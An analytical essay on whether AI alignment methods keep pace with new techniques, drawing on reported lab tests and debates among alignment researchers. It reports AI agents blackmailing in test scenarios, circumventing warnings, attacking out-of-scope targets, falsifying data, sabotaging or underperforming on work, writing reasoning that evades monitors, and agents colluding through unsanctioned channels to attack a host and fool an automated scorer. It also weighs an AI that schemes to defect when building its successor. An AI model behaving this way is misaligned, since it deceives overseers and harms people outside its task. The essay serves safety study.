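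Nearly all of the safety training for Claude 4 had consisted of conversations without tools. The model also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that it was playing a character from a story. If reward had caused the behaviour, one would expect later reinforcement learning to undo the researchers' fix, but it didn't.

Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in similar dilemmas reduced its rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its values reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens (words or pieces of words) reduced it to about 1%. The researchers then matched that result with 3 million tokens of very different examples, in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice.

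To produce the advice, Claude drafted a problem and an answer, then rewrote the answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written statement of the principles it wants Claude to follow. Without that rewriting, the rate was 19%. The procedure resembles one round of amplification and distillation, because the model gave better answers in several passes with a written guide than in a single pass, and training then passed on the improvement. But no person worked through the questions with the model, and one successful round is little evidence that a hundred rounds would succeed.

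OpenAI's newer models have improved too. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in tests set in realistic workplaces, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment, 18.8% of the time, compared with 3.4% for its successor, Astra. A written policy on when to ask for approval reduced Sol's rate to 8.0% and Astra's to 3.0%. OpenAI also built a test after Astra's training had ended, in which a warning blocks the agent's way. Sol tried to get round the warning in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

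This is close to the good case by Christiano's standard for adaptation work. A few million tokens is a tiny share of what a leading model learns from, and engineers already knew how to train on examples and written principles. But they had to discover that training on dilemmas like those in a test can hide a fault without removing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

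The repairs also don't work in every situation. Anthropic still found concerning behaviour when it simulated a wider range of deployments. Four Anthropic case studies, on models from several companies, include sabotaged code and help with fraud. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra difficult simulated security exercises. When the rules didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. With a more explicit ban, it did so in 2 of 500. The clearer rule prevented most of these attacks, but nobody can write down every rule in advance.

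### What written reasoning reveals

Long reinforcement learning on written reasoning made oversight easier at first, because a second AI could check the text for bad intentions. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a mid-2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

A little over a year later, OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning revealed substantially less about its behaviour than that of earlier models. One concern is that Astra can control how it writes its reasoning, so it might also be able to write reasoning that satisfies a monitor. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules while they reasoned, such as using only lower-case letters. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the rules 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5.

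In ordinary use, most of the decline occurred because Astra wrote less. When it wrote more, the difference from Sol mostly disappeared, though not on every test. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a hard task requires inside unrelated text, so a complicated scheme should still leave a trace in its written reasoning. But the range of tasks that need no written reasoning is growing. Tests by the UK institute suggest that the length of task Astra can complete without written reasoning may have increased about tenfold.

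The increase in control happened during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes to the network's architecture did not cause it. The architecture may still matter later. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, networks that pass information through the same layers repeatedly. Several safety experts feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping that reasoning open to monitoring.

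If OpenAI is right about the cause, more training of the same kind was enough to weaken the safeguard, without a new design. That fits poorly with Christiano's view that trouble should come mainly from new techniques.

#### When models recognise a test

Written reasoning also shows how often a model suspects that it is being watched. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff with simulated tools. Astra mentioned a possible test in its reasoning in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra had 34 cases of serious misbehavior, and Sol had 73. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases when OpenAI excluded every task on which either model mentioned a possible test, so these stated suspicions don't explain the improvement. However, a model that writes less may also state fewer of its suspicions.

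Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found higher rates in its own scenarios, where Astra mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo had three days for its tests and did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

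OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned and harder to monitor than Sol. The difficulty of monitoring Astra makes the claim of better alignment harder to check, including the encouraging results for agents with tools.

Existing methods have filled part of the gap. OpenAI's monitors now read an agent's actions as well as its reasoning, and the company expects many highly destructive actions to be obvious even without the reasoning. In one sabotage test, Astra almost never got past a sensitive monitor that could see everything. Deliberately poor work is much harder to catch because it looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI also monitors every use of Astra with tools, which it says has a "significant compute cost". Iterated amplification was supposed to put most of its overhead in training, whereas monitoring adds overhead each time someone uses the model.

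OpenAI says that if later models decline as much, it would probably soon be far less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It is investigating replacements, such as monitors that read the network's internal activity. Anthropic considers that approach promising but sees a substantial risk that such monitors will fail on cases unlike their training data. A safeguard whose replacement depends on unfinished research fails the adaptation rule. Christiano's scheme already faced this problem, though, because it always needed a way to learn what a network knows without trusting its explanations.

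### Many agents working together

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. An estimated 30–40% of the exercises were impossible to complete by the permitted route, and many of the agents that joined the attack had been given one of these.

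None of this required a new kind of network. Engineers ran many agents at once and gave some of them enough budget to work for days. One researcher also told the investigators that the agents' training had included cooperation in some cases.

Much of the behaviour looks like ordinary reward-seeking on a large scale. It is harder to explain why some agents risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the others, since an agent that cared only about its own score would not do that. Perhaps training had rewarded cooperation and the agents learned to help one another even when nobody wanted them to, which would be another case of an imperfect reward. The investigators couldn't settle this because the effect of training was outside the scope of their inquiry and they couldn't query the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. According to The Decoder, METR has documented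 dozens more such incidents across all the major AI companies and wants independent researchers to trace incidents like these to their causes in training.

Christiano described a danger in which a group goes wrong although every member is corrigible. This incident was different because the individual agents behaved badly. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway. Cooperation let them achieve things that probably none of them could have done alone.

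The inquiry showed how hard it is to oversee a group. Three people had six days to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. An amplified team would face a similar risk in every round, because most of its members are copies of the previous agent.

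OpenAI responded with stricter isolation and more monitoring. In August, it said a significant number of workloads were still paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. Astra also did better than Sol in tests designed after the incident. On similar exercises, Astra speculated about contacting other agents in under 4% of cases, compared with 43% for Sol. When OpenAI gave each model a staged message board with improper instructions, Sol followed them 52% of the time and Astra never did. Both tests involved one agent at a time, so they don't measure what a thousand copies of Astra would do together. OpenAI says they also miss communication among agents working for the same user, which it has seen in internal testing.

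One of the investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one people get. Garriga-Alonso is more hopeful and thinks people can fail many times and learn from it. The aftermath also fits that view, since OpenAI changed its safeguards. But OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and two months of these smaller failures did not prevent the attack, whether or not anyone had noticed them.

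### One old problem or several new ones?

A sceptic about Christiano's prediction could describe all of these failures as one problem. A rater's approval, a finished task and a pass from a scorer are all stand-ins for what people want, and a stronger learner finds more ways to achieve the stand-in without doing what people want. Many of the fixes were familiar too, such as writing better examples, stating principles more clearly, penalising cheating and isolating the agents.

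The argument for the prediction is that each change undermined an assumption behind an earlier safeguard. The table lists that assumption for each change, along with the verdict under the adaptation rule. The verdicts are interpretations, and some have stronger evidence than others.

| Change | Assumption that failed | Work needed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning on human ratings | Raters can tell good answers from bad ones | Routine preference training, for ordinary chat | Old problem, manageable where people can judge the answers |
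| Tools and long tasks | Good conduct in conversation carries over to actions | Varied practice and a few million tokens of well-reasoned examples | Mostly modest work |
| Long written reasoning | A model writes down what it is thinking | New ways to inspect a model, still at the research stage | Beyond existing methods |
| Many agents | Agents that should be separate stay separate | Isolation, monitoring and more training | Undecided until someone tests large groups |

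The table only partly supports the prediction. The available methods were clearly inadequate for one change, and Christiano had years earlier described the difficulty it exposed.

If the sceptic is right that a single problem gets worse as learners get stronger, then the laboratories' methods fail Christiano's test for scalability even within one technique. Iterated amplification was meant to solve that problem by strengthening the overseer along with the agent. The sceptic's account is therefore a reason to doubt that every technique needs its own solution, but also a reason to look for a method that scales within one technique. We can't tell from the record whether iterated amplification would have been that method.

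This is also an imperfect test of what happens when the technique changes, because the systems in the table are all neural networks that learn first from text and then from reward. Christiano had in mind differences as large as the one between a model-free agent and a planner with its own model of the world. A network that did most of its reasoning where engineers couldn't see it would differ more from the systems in the table, and engineers have much less experience aligning such a network.

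Even so, safety work has had to change often. Four major changes in eight years average one every two years, or one every four years counting only the two harder cases. Both rates are much faster than the comfortable case of a new technique every thirty years. Safety work has also not always finished before the next release. OpenAI was still investigating why Astra had gained so much control over its written reasoning when it released the model.

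## Can an aligned AI solve the next alignment problem?

If iterated amplification aligns only one technique, people will need another solution when the next technique arrives. By then they would have a capable AI that is trying to help them, and the obvious plan is to give it the job. Four things have to be true for this to work:

1. The AI is trying to make its successors aligned.
2. It can work out how.
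3. It finishes before anyone deploys the new technique unaligned.
4. People can check its answer.

People need to check an AI's work even if it is both willing and able to solve the problem, because they can't observe its motives or the limits of its ability directly and have to judge them partly by that work. They may also have to persuade rival companies and governments to adopt the answer.

### Good intentions and a bad successor

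Christiano warned that people could solve alignment and still die because a well-meaning AI could fail. In *Prize for probable problems*, he treated such a failure as a lack of competence. He wrote that an aligned AI would at least be trying to solve the next alignment problem but might not be good enough at it.

Suppose the shipping company asks its aligned fleet agent to prepare the switch to a planner with a learned model of the world. The agent runs every test it can think of and approves the planner, which later turns out to falsify port records in a way no test revealed. The fleet agent was aligned throughout by Christiano's definition, and the failure falls outside the scheme by his human test.

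Motives are worth separating from competence. In a 2018 discussion of the definition, the researcher Rohin Shah argued that an AI that tries to do what people want will make mistakes, but is much less likely to cause human extinction. He allowed for exceptions, such as an AI that builds an unaligned successor. Good motives therefore offer less protection against this mistake than against most others.

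In the same discussion, Wei Dai objected that classifying problems such as the manipulation of people's values as "competence" problems makes them sound less urgent than they are. He found the division useful for breaking up a large problem but didn't think the urgent problems all fell on one side of it.

Christiano agreed that definitions shouldn't settle which research matters most. He still thought motives were the more urgent problem, for reasons he called entirely quantitative. He put the chance of clearly superhuman AI within 20 years (counting years by how much thinking gets done) at more than a third, and guessed that misalignment would destroy about 20% of the future's value in those cases. One third of 20%, spread over 20 years, is about 0.3% of the future's value a year. He guessed that work on how society's values change would do perhaps a tenth as much good as work on motives.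 Dai thought well-motivated AI was about as likely to ruin human values as badly motivated AI was to cause a catastrophe, and put both risks above 20%.

Dai and Christiano did not resolve this, but they disagreed less about what to do. Dai said that even a risk ten times smaller deserved about a tenth as many researchers, and that as far as he knew, this one had none. Christiano was happy with that ratio.

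Aligning a successor is also a competence problem under the definition, but it seems unlikely to be a minor one. If techniques change every few years, an aligned AI may face it almost immediately.

### Can it be trusted to improve itself?

MIRI spent years on a version of the successor problem called stable self-improvement. The aim was to design an agent that is willing to modify itself and will almost certainly keep the same goal afterwards. The mathematical difficulty is that an agent can't prove that everything it believes is true, so it is unclear why it should trust a successor that reasons the same way.

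Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay from Christiano's blog, argues that people can leave the next alignment problem to the AI. Suppose agent A shares people's values and estimates things as well as they do. When A considers building agent B, it estimates the value of B's existence as it would any other quantity. A may get it wrong, but no more predictably than people would, so it should weigh the risks of building B about as sensibly as they would. People act on their own reasoning because it has usually been right, without first demanding a proof that it is sound.

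Christiano also doubted that a self-improving AI would need to get an enormous number of changes right. Ten improvements of 30% each make a system almost 14 times as efficient (1.3^10), and by then its earlier design work is obsolete. He therefore thought in terms of "tens" of changes, not billions. Saving up small changes until they are worth 30% together sacrifices little speed, because even at the end of the wait the AI is working at 77% (1/1.3) of the speed it could have had. The previous version can also monitor its successor at work and compare the two.

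He worried most about errors that the new AI would be motivated to conceal. He thought programmers would rarely introduce one by accident, because most bugs just make a program work badly, while this kind would have to leave the program behaving almost exactly as intended as it pursued a slightly different goal.

This argument is strongest for modest changes to a design that people already understand, but a new technique may not come in steps of 30%. When a company replaces a model-free agent with a planner, the old agent has no long record of similar systems to learn from. Hidden errors also seem more likely when training produces the successor than when a programmer edits it, since training can reward an agent that conceals a different goal.

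Christiano's conclusion also doesn't imply that people will get an aligned version of a new technique. An agent with well-calibrated beliefs knows when it doesn't know how to build a safe successor, and it can refuse to build one. That protects people from a reckless choice by their own AI, but Christiano acknowledged that cautious developers might then fall behind competitors who let their systems' values change. He thought the AI could work on this problem too, and that working on it years in advance wouldn't help much.

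#### Whose successor?

An AI with the wrong goals also has a reason to study alignment, because a more capable successor might not share those goals. In building one, the AI would face the same danger that people face when they build AI. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) uses this argument to challenge the usual assumption that any AI able to improve itself would do so because greater ability helps with almost any goal.

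The need to solve alignment first might delay runaway self-improvement, but it wouldn't make the process safe, because an AI that solved the problem could build successors loyal to itself. People might watch it do excellent alignment research without learning whose goals the next system will have. There could also be a period in which AI can improve itself but can't yet control the result, and not every AI would be cautious enough to wait.

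Good conduct on ordinary tasks is weak evidence here as well. In a reply in the discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, the writer imagines an AI that plans to carry out six-month projects faithfully and then defect when it is put in charge of creating its successor. The writer thinks people might be able to detect such a thought, and that detecting it is a more tractable problem than ensuring good behaviour in situations very unlike training. OpenAI has had difficulty monitoring Astra's written reasoning, which makes detection harder to rely on, at least until researchers can read a network's internal activity.

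#### Understanding power without understanding motives

An aligned AI could also be better at building powerful systems than at controlling them. Defenders of Christiano's view reply that this would be strange. They argue that an AI that can explain why its design works so well should also be able to explain why that design makes it try to do the right thing, particularly with help from the people who aligned it.

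Engineers have built very capable neural networks without being able to explain the networks' intelligence or motives. An AI could make its successor the same way, by trying many designs and keeping whichever scores best. It wouldn't need a deep understanding of intelligence to produce a more powerful system, and people couldn't infer from its success that it understood motives.

### A minimal viable product for alignment

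Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, proposed in 2022 that researchers aim for an AI aligned well enough to help find a complete solution to alignment, instead of looking for one directly. He called such an AI a minimal viable product, the software industry's term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. It wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work much faster and try many ideas in parallel. It could work without internet access. It also wouldn't have to tell people everything it knew, as long as some of what it told them was useful.

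A year later, OpenAI adopted a similar plan. *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, describes a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever that wanted to build a roughly human-level AI that could be trusted to do alignment research, then use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem. The team gave itself four years, until the middle of 2027.

The plan is now close to the industry's default. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, AI companies have effectively admitted that they will have to hand safety work to AI once AI can improve itself. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that the companies fear humanity will otherwise get "left in the dust."

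Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) gives the fullest defence of this approach. He compares two ways to build an aligned superintelligence, an AI far better than any human expert at almost every intellectual task. People could do all the research themselves, or they could first build AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts. If they can do all the research themselves, they can also do the easier job of building the AI researcher, and then use its help. But they might be able to build the AI researcher even if they couldn't build the superintelligence without help, so using AI could succeed where working alone would fail.

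Critics reject the assumption that the researcher is much easier to build. They argue that nobody knows how to give a specific goal to any AI, weak or strong. They also argue that thoroughly aligning even a weak AI would require understanding minds so deeply that most of that understanding would also apply to a superintelligence. Finally, they doubt that an AI could make real progress on alignment before it became dangerously capable.

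The reply is that the first AI researcher doesn't need perfect values. It has to avoid scheming against people and make an honest effort on open-ended work that is hard to check, which is closer to Christiano's corrigibility than to a complete account of human values. It also doesn't have to align a superintelligence directly. It could start by aligning a system slightly more capable than the best human experts, which could then work on the next one. This is the same induction as in iterated amplification, except that each AI can invent a new alignment method for its successor instead of repeating the same one.

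Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* uses "deferring" to mean letting AI do virtually all the work of developing aligned successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. It recommends deferring to AI that is only slightly more capable than this work requires, because a hidden failure of alignment is more dangerous in a more capable AI. If AI becomes dangerous before it becomes good enough at alignment research, no level of capability will be sufficient for the work without also being dangerous.

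Carlsmith thinks there will likely be a period when AI can do useful alignment research. An AI capable of taking control from people should also be capable of expert alignment research, not least because it would eventually have to align its own successors. Getting that research from it safely is harder, because a scheming AI can sabotage its work or deliberately underperform. His minimal product also lets people supervise the research and step in when they see a problem. Deferring in Redwood Research's sense gives up most of that oversight.

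Christiano welcomed Leike's proposal. He said weak AI that helps with alignment was a significant part of his optimism, and a major reason why his own research might turn out not to matter in the long run. He still wanted people to work on alignment in advance, because delegation could fail in several ways:

- AI could be worse at alignment than at causing trouble, or weak at particular parts of the work that people would still have to do.
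- People might be unable to tell what counts as progress.
- Some work might have to happen in sequence, so that late effort couldn't make up for a slow start.
- The problem might have no solution, in which case people would benefit from learning this early enough to avoid dangerous kinds of AI.

He considered getting good alignment research from early AI about as important as doing the research directly.

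### Can people recognise a good answer?

Leike suggests asking an AI for a hundred alignment ideas, or a million, and keeping the best. His plan depends on promising ideas being easier to recognize than to think of, and he finds them much easier to recognize.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that selecting the proposals that impress a reviewer also selects the ones that fool a reviewer. Another participant in the discussion illustrated this with made-up numbers. Suppose 2^200 possible documents would look like promising alignment proposals to a human expert, and 2^100 of them are correct. If an AI picks at random from the promising documents, the chance that its choice is correct is

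2^100 / 2^200 = 2^−100

or about 1 in 10^30. Asking for a more impressive proposal may not help, because the wrong ones can be just as impressive.

Christiano answered that the same calculation would also rule out human research. Almost every document that a person could write to impress a reviewer is wrong, yet people sometimes write correct papers because they follow methods of thinking that tend to lead to the truth. An AI trained to follow the same methods would also be much more likely to write a correct paper than if it chose at random. Wentworth replied that people can observe some of their own thinking and so can trust the process as well as the result. An AI may think so differently from people that faking a human-sounding explanation would be easier for it than reasoning that way.

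The calculation is therefore a poor estimate of how often AI research would be wrong, but it shows that people can't judge a proposal by its appearance alone. They also need evidence about the process that produced it.

#### Why a few mistakes matter

Leike later made the standard more precise. Reviewers can miss many good proposals, because an AI can always produce more, as long as they accept few bad ones.

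Suppose an AI writes a million proposals, of which 1,000 are good, and reviewers accept only 10% of the good ones.

| Share of bad proposals that reviewers accept | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | Chance that an accepted proposal is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 9,990 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 10 | 91% |

Ten million proposals would give ten times as many accepted ideas in every row, but the last column wouldn't change. More computing power makes up for the good proposals that reviewers miss, but not for the bad ones they accept. Training the AI on the reviewers' approval could make this worse, since it would learn which bad proposals they accept. Leike thought people were unlikely to meet this standard alone, but hoped they could with AI assistants that point out flaws.

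He also argued that if people can't recognise a correct alignment proposal from an AI, they will have just as much trouble with proposals from other people, and nobody will be able to persuade the world to adopt the right one. A commenter thought people were more likely to have the opposite problem of being too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws.

The commenter gave the example of cryptography, where designing the widely used cipher AES may have taken only about a tenth of the effort that researchers had spent learning which attacks a good cipher must resist. Nobody can yet prove that AES is secure. Christiano thought the example favoured him, because recognising a good cipher or an attack is still easier than coming up with one. Both points can be true, since decades of earlier work have made checking a new cipher fairly quick. Alignment research is a much younger field.

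#### The ignorant client

Wentworth argues that a client who knows little about a field may misunderstand good advice, fail to notice bad advice, and describe the job so poorly that an honest expert solves the wrong problem. This ignorance limits how much useful help the client can buy. He thinks people who hand alignment to an AI would be in the same position, and that their best preparation is to understand alignment better themselves.

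*Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* summarises his worry and Yudkowsky's as "garbage-in, garbage-out." People want AI to do this research because they can't do it themselves, so they would train the AI on their confused ideas. Grading the AI's work instead of writing examples for it might help only a little. In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how suddenly AI would become powerful, and well-informed readers couldn't tell who was right. People might be no better at judging an AI's research, even if it made reasonable points.

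People may struggle to evaluate research they couldn't have produced, which is a serious objection when the research is mostly argument. But people often judge work beyond their own ability by testing it, and a good deal of alignment research makes predictions that an experiment can check.

#### Starting with the work that experiments can test

Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. His categories also suggest an order for handing over the work. The alignment examples in the last column are illustrations, and some are hypothetical.

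| Carlsmith's category | How people check it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | See whether an agreed measure improved | Reduce how often a model gets round a known warning |
| Normal science | Run experiments, test predictions and check the mathematics | Find out whether a training method also works on new kinds of task |
| Conceptual research | Mostly think and argue about it | Decide whether corrigibility would survive in an AI far more capable than people |

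Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the alignment research that resembles normal science, because humans have a good record in normal science. He is less optimistic about conceptual research, which he compares to philosophy, among other things. Philosophers have often failed to agree after centuries of work.

He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve how people evaluate everything else. Thousands of automated researchers could test whether debate helps judges, study how a model's behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't, and develop tools to detect scheming. If a model turns out to be honest on a very wide range of checkable problems, and its internal workings look the same when it works on conceptual ones, people have some reason to trust it on those too.

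The plan is weakest where it moves from work people can check to work they can't. A model could learn to be careful only where someone might find its mistakes. It could also be honest everywhere but have poor judgement about philosophy, and no test of honesty would reveal that. AI critics can help with some of this, but Carlsmith doubts that they would let people with no special training judge new work in string theory. The obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano found raise the same doubt about experts who use AI critics.

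An AI that isn't scheming may still be unreliable at alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) defines scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective, and describes a plan that begins by building agents for experimental alignment work and confirming that they aren't scheming. An agent can pass that test and still sometimes exploit flaws in how people score its work. In alignment research, the score may be a measure of safety, so an agent that exploits those flaws produces false evidence that the next AI is safe.

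The Hugging Face investigators' reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol is a small example of the danger. Sol's analysis would be a poor basis for approving a successor, even if Sol wasn't scheming.

### Will the answer arrive in time?

Even a correct and checkable solution is useless if another company has already deployed the new technique without it. Leike named this as one of the main drawbacks of his own plan. Experimental alignment research is similar to ordinary machine-learning research, so an AI that can do one can probably do the other. By the time it contributes much to alignment, it may also be speeding up the development of new techniques. Leike expected AI to speed up that development whether or not anyone built an AI to do alignment research.

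If AI speeds up alignment and capabilities research equally, it doesn't change which finishes first. Suppose people need three years to align a technique, but someone will deploy it in two. If AI makes everything ten times faster, alignment takes 3.6 months and deployment comes after 2.4. Alignment still finishes after deployment, and people have much less time to notice the problem.

The two may not speed up equally, however. Suppose AI does most research tasks 100 times faster but can't accelerate tasks that have to wait for people, such as deciding whether a result is convincing. If such tasks make up 20% of alignment research and 5% of the work on new techniques, then

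- alignment research speeds up by 1 / (0.20 + 0.80/100) = 4.8 times
- work on new techniques speeds up by 1 / (0.05 + 0.95/100) = 16.8 times

Alignment would now take about seven and a half months, but deployment would come after about six weeks. A modest difference in how much each field depends on human judgement has turned a one-year delay into a situation where alignment takes about five times as long as the time available.

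A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that alignment research may be harder to automate than capabilities research, and that no amount of effort could remove this risk. The commenter points out that people can ultimately judge capabilities work by objective results, such as revenue or the production of chips and electricity, but must rely on fallible human judgement to assess alignment work. Developers of new capabilities can also recover from almost any failure and try again.

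Carlsmith argues that companies have a strong commercial reason to improve evaluation, because poor evaluation also slows the automation of capabilities work and most other valuable research. He admits that the improvement may come too late, after AI has begun to accelerate its own development.

In his comments on Leike's plan, Christiano expected self-improvement to become critical at about the time AI surpassed people at AI research, and gave roughly even odds that this would happen before AI surpassed them at alignment. He also thought AI would likely be very helpful with alignment well before it became dangerous enough to try to kill people, rejecting Yudkowsky's view that any AI clever enough to help would already be trying to do so.

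#### Buying time

People can also deliberately slow or limit the development of more powerful AI, which Carlsmith calls capability restraint. He considers it extremely important even if automated research goes well, because a company may have an excellent AI researcher and still fail to give it enough time, computing power or staff. He also worries that long worldwide pauses would be hard to achieve. If people can arrange only a short delay, he thinks their prospects depend heavily on whether they have automated alignment research by then.

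How much a delay helps depends on what it delays. In the example above, a six-month pause would be just enough if it applied only to deployment of the new technique and alignment work continued at full speed. If the pause also stopped use of the AI doing the alignment research, most of the benefit would disappear. But continuing to use that AI isn't safe if nobody can trust it.

Competition matters less if using the safe method puts developers at little disadvantage. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, argues that the method only needs to be competitive enough, given the actual competitors, to prevent a disaster. It doesn't have to match the most reckless alternative in every possible future. Most developers don't want to lose control of their own AI, so better information about the danger and a free copy of the solution may be enough to persuade them. This is less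 demanding than Christiano's 2017 requirements, which called for aligned AI to compete without any help from coordination.

### Ten problems in a row

Each new technique brings a new alignment problem that people and their AI must solve in time, so the risks compound as they do over rounds of training. If they solve each problem in time with independent probability q, they solve ten in a row with probability q^10, which is 0.60 at q = 0.95 and 0.35 at q = 0.90.

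One commenter on *Prize for probable problems* found it hard to understand why Christiano expected AI risk to reduce the future's value by only 10–20%, when his scheme had many ways to fail and could at best solve one problem in a series. If there were ten equally risky problems and failing at any one destroyed everything, an expected loss of 10–20% would require q, the chance of solving each problem, to be about 0.98 or 0.99.

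That calculation holds q constant, but the AI that works on the tenth problem would be far more capable than the one that worked on the first. The problems may also get harder or arrive faster. The table shows how much it matters whether q rises or falls.

| Chance of solving each problem in time | Chance of solving all ten |
|---|---|
| 99% every time | 90% |
| 95% every time | 60% |
| 90% every time | 35% |
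| 90% at first, with the risk of failure halving each time | 81% |
| 98% at first, with the risk of failure rising by 2 points each time | 31% |

The last sequence starts with much better odds than the one above it but ends with much worse odds. An impressive result on the next alignment problem would therefore be weak evidence about the whole series, unless people also knew whether the problems were getting easier for AI to solve.

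More capable helpers would raise q if their skill at alignment grew faster than the difficulty of the problems. General methods would also raise q, because less of each problem would be new. For example, tools for reading what a network has learned could help align planners as well as model-free agents. q falls when new techniques arrive faster, because there is less time to align each one, and when competition rewards developers who skip alignment work.

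General methods also make the outcomes less independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one method works for all ten techniques, and that otherwise people have a 90% chance of solving each problem. The overall chance of solving any one problem is then 95%, and the chance of solving all ten is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.35, or about 67%. If the problems were independent, with the same 95% chance each, the chance of solving all ten would be about 60%. The danger would be that people misjudge the general method and keep using it after it has stopped working.

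Carlsmith thinks today's researchers should aim for safe help from the first superintelligent systems and leave the problem of scaling further to those systems, rather than try to get through all ten themselves. If the systems try their hardest and can't find a safe way forward, people wouldn't have found one either. The systems can then report the failure, and people can decide not to build the next generation.

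This possibility changes the calculation, because an unsolved problem is fatal only if someone uses the new technique anyway. Suppose an aligned AI solves 80% of new alignment problems in time. Of the other 20%, it recognises three-quarters as unsolved and warns people, but mistakenly declares the rest solved. If everyone heeds the warnings, only the problems it wrongly declared solved lead to disaster, so people survive each new technique with probability 0.95. If some developer ignores half of the warnings, that probability falls to 0.875 and the chance of surviving ten techniques drops from 60% to 26%, even though the AI is just as skilled and honest.
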